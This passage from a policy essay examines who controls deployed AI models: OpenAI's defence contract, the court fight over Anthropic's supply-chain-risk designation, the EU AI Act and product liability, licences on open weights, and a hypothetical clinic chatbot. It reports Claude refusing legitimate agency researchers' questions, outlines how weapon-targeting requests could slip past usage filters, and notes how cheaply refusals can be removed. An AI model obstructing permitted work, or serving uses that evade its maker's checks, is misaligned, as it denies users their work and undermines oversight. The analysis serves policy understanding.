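OpenAI argues that its arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on an edge device, such as a computer in the weapon itself. The argument has some merit. Without the weights, the department can't load the model into a drone, retrain it to stop refusing, or keep using it after OpenAI cuts off access. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link, so a weapon that relied on a distant server for every decision would often be useless in battle.

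But the computer that chooses a target can be outside the weapon. Suppose a drone circles above a road and sends back a picture every few seconds. A model in the cloud picks out a vehicle, another program sends the vehicle's position to the drone, and simple software on board steers the drone there. No human has approved the attack, and a delay of two or three seconds would make little difference. The department could also have a cloud model write target-recognition software that then runs on the weapon without any connection.

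OpenAI's filters might catch such uses, but would have to recognise them from the requests. A question about which vehicle in a photograph is a tank looks the same whether an analyst or a weapon's software sends it. Thousands of similar requests at regular intervals might reveal the weapon, and OpenAI's cleared staff might know what the project is for. The company has not explained how its filters would distinguish an analyst's requests from a weapon's.

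The contract has to limit any uses that the technical barriers don't prevent. Its published wording allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites, sets conditions for developing and using them but doesn't ban them.

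OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the clause about human control refers to department policy without a date.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause against domestic surveillance. It usefully covers personal data that the government buys from companies, but it forbids only intentional or deliberate surveillance. A filter can detect a request for information about a person more easily than it can detect the intention behind the request.

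OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms. According to the California court, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to staff that the news site The Information published. The remark is weak evidence, because Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day it won the work that Anthropic had lost.

A contract can show only what control a company has promised to exercise. Records of use would be better evidence of the control it actually exercises, because they would show how many requests the filters block, how often OpenAI's staff object, and how the department responds. Outsiders are unlikely to see those records for a classified network.

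### The case against Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the department announced it would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work.

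Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations, set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto". Michael later told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted to approve operations, and says it offered contract language giving up any such power.

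The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

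The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on Anthropic's influence over the model before delivery and on the possibility of future updates.

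The law in this second case covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model not to perform certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its motive.

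Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the ruling, had hinted at this reasoning in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether one considered the current model or the next, because the department would need a completely different one within three months. Even if nobody can tamper with the installed copy, the same company supplies its replacement, which may refuse different things.

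The government could also point to an actual refusal. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which raised the fear that it might refuse during a battle and lead to deaths. The California court describes what is probably the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That agency was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can obstruct a legitimate user without anyone at the company deciding that it should, but it is much weaker evidence about the version on the military's classified systems.

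Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the government could now use the law against any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that the law might also cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills.

The designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

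The government's choice of which company to work with seems to have depended on contract terms, not technical control. If OpenAI's description is right, it has more power over the daily use of its models than Anthropic ever had, since it can change the filters and cut off the service. But OpenAI accepted the term "all lawful purposes". Anthropic quotes a filing in which the government says the actions against Anthropic would not have happened if it had accepted the equivalent term.

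### Several suppliers, some of them open

On 1 May the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Oracle and the NVIDIA-backed startup Reflection to put their AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes Michael saying it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He described the inclusion of open-source suppliers as a new effort. Some of the companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the department did not announce when the models would arrive.

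Having several suppliers helps if one withdraws or raises its prices, but helps less if they all train their models to refuse the same tasks. An open-weight model gives the department more independence, but the supplier can then restrict its use only through a licence or a contract.

NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* presents openness as a security advantage because independent researchers can find weaknesses in a public model that its maker missed, and the maker can then correct them. The company announces a project with Palantir, a defence software firm, to customise its open Nemotron models for government agencies. The agencies will train the models on their own data, run them on air-gapped networks and own the resulting weights.

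The argument is sound for the public model, as the open-weights research described earlier shows, but weaker for the customised one. Outside researchers can't examine weights that an agency has trained on secret data and keeps behind an air gap, and that training can introduce faults the public version lacks. When researchers find a weakness in the public model, someone at the agency still has to check whether the private copy shares it and transfer a fix across the air gap. NVIDIA sells the chips and support software for such installations, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

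### What the EU asks of a model's maker

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian uses, it divides responsibility among the organisation that makes a model, the one that builds a product from it and the one that uses the product. The Act calls the first two "providers", so the term includes a developer that publishes weights and runs no servers, although in everyday use it means a company that serves a model from its own infrastructure.

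Since 2 August 2025 the makers of general-purpose models have had four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

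Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if anyone may use, change and share them and if the weights and basic technical information are public. Some open-weight models can be downloaded but don't meet these conditions. For example, the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to ask for separate permission.

The exemption also does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their makers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties apply whether or not a company publishes the model's weights, although a company that has published them can do much less about an incident afterwards.

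Someone who modifies a model can become its provider too. The guidelines set a rough threshold: the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The usual estimate of that computing is:

*calculations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens*

Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A company that fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of its own records uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations, one 500,000th of the threshold. So almost nobody who customises a model will take on its maker's duties.

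The same is true of people who remove a model's refusals, since that takes very little computing. Because the threshold measures the size of a change rather than its danger, it spares small firms a great deal of paperwork, but the most harmful alterations usually fall outside this part of the Act.

A separate set of rules covers the finished product, which the Act calls an AI system. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, such as ones that sort job applications or serve as safety components in certain machines. A company that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of that system, no matter how little computing it used. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

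SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut down completely every copy they controlled. The requirement would not have covered copies downloaded to other people's machines, which developers would have had no way to shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Liability follows control of updates

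The AI Act sets duties towards the authorities. Whether an injured person can claim compensation depends on other laws, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under product liability, the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that anyone was careless.

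The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A business can't use the directive to recover money it lost because a model gave it bad figures.

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the manufacturer still had control of the product and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. But if the manufacturer supplied the needed update and the owner failed to install it, the manufacturer is not liable for its absence.

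The table shows how this applies to the four arrangements. It is an interpretation of the directive's text, because no court has yet ruled on a language model under the directive.

| Arrangement | Who can supply a repair | Who would probably answer for a missing repair |
|---|---|---|
| Served by a provider | Provider | Provider |
| On-device | Platform owner | Platform owner, until the repair is available and the user puts off installing it |
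| Closed model at the customer's site | Vendor | Vendor, until it delivers a repair that the customer fails to install |
| Open-weight and self-hosted | Whoever runs the model; the maker can publish a new version | Unclear for the maker; whoever altered the model may answer for the alteration |

On a phone, the platform owner would bear the risk until it finished the repair, which took 160 days for Apple's filters. Bearing that risk would give the owner a reason to hurry that a privacy promise or usage policy does not.

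Open-weight models are the hardest case. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which protects a hobbyist who shares a model. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers has a weaker claim to the exemption, though it may argue that the free release was not commercial. Courts will also have to decide whether a maker that can post a new version online still has "control" over a copy someone downloaded a year earlier.

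It is also unclear whether a chatbot that gives bad advice counts as a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the fault lay in the information, not the paper. A chatbot's maker could argue that bad medical advice is also just information. A claimant could reply that a chatbot is software, which the new directive expressly covers, and that producing the advice is its function.

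The European Commission proposed a second law to make claims over careless use of AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's rules.

### Licences on machines that nobody can see

The maker of a downloadable model can forbid certain uses in its licence. Meta's policy for Llama, for example, rules out military uses and the unlicensed practice of medicine. Other makers set few restrictions. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, and asks users to obey the law.

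To enforce a restriction, the maker has to find out about the breach, identify who is responsible, and persuade a court to act. Each step is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. The maker receives no prompts or records, the download may have come from someone else's copy, and the user may live in a country whose courts will not help. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it doesn't, the maker may have a claim only against people who agreed to the licence.

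In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it. The breach came to light through a paper the researchers had published, and Meta would probably never have learned of it otherwise.

Google's terms for Gemma 3 went further and reserved the right to restrict the model's use "remotely or otherwise". Google can restrict use remotely on its own services, but not on a computer with no internet connection.

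Licence restrictions work best on organisations that are easy to find and worth suing. A bank's lawyers will read the terms, and a hosting company may drop a model or a customer to avoid a dispute. The restrictions work worst on the anonymous users they are mainly meant to stop. Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude Gov had the same weakness, even though the company knew who its customer was.

Makers also use licences to limit their liability. Apache 2.0 provides software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. The disclaimer may hold between the maker and a company that downloads the model, but the Product Liability Directive does not let a manufacturer use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

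### A clinic's chatbot

Suppose that in 2027 a private clinic in the EU wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions without sending their records to an outside company. It hires a contractor, who downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, fine-tunes it on the clinic's leaflets and old messages, compresses it to 4 bits and installs it on the clinic's server. The contractor checks that the chatbot answers common questions well, but nobody adds a filter or tests it on dangerous questions. A patient who has missed a dose of a blood thinner asks what to do, the chatbot recommends a double dose, and the patient is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

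| Party | How it could have prevented the harm | What it can do now | Why it may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the original model | Better training, and clear warnings about medical use | Publish a corrected version | If the original was defective and the release was commercial |
| Contractor | Testing the altered model on dangerous questions | Retrain or replace the model, if its contract requires this | As manufacturer of the altered product, or for breach of contract |
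| Clinic | Sending questions about doses to a nurse | Switch the chatbot off and warn other patients | For careless treatment, or as manufacturer if it had the product made for its own use |

Only the clinic can stop the harm the same day. The maker doesn't know the clinic exists, and the contractor may have no access to the server once the job is finished. If the clinic had used a hosted model, the provider might have noticed similar complaints from other customers and corrected the fault for all of them. With a local model, a second clinic with the same contractor could go on giving the same advice.

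Because the weights are available, the parties can investigate the cause better than they could with most hosted models. An expert can put the patient's question to the original model and the altered one 100 times each. If the original recommends a double dose once and the altered model does so 30 times, the fine-tuning or compression probably caused the error, which weakens the contractor's defense. If both do so 30 times, the maker bears more of the responsibility, though it could still reply that it never offered the model for medical use.

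The patient's claim also depends on when each version was released or put into use. If the maker released the original model before 9 December 2026, the older liability rules probably apply to it, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software at all. The new directive should cover the altered version, which went into use in 2027. The patient would therefore probably have an easier claim against the contractor or the clinic than against the original model's maker.

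The clinic or its contractor may also have created a medical device by giving the model a medical purpose. Medical devices have their own EU safety rules and can count as high-risk systems under the AI Act. When the Act's postponed rules apply, an organisation that uses such a system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it appears dangerous.

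The clinic may not have kept any records, perhaps because it chose a local model to protect patients' privacy. The patient would then have trouble proving what the chatbot had recommended, and the best evidence might be a screenshot. The clinic could not find the other patients who had received the same advice. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume a defect if the company refuses, but it can't make the clinic hand over a conversation that the server never stored.
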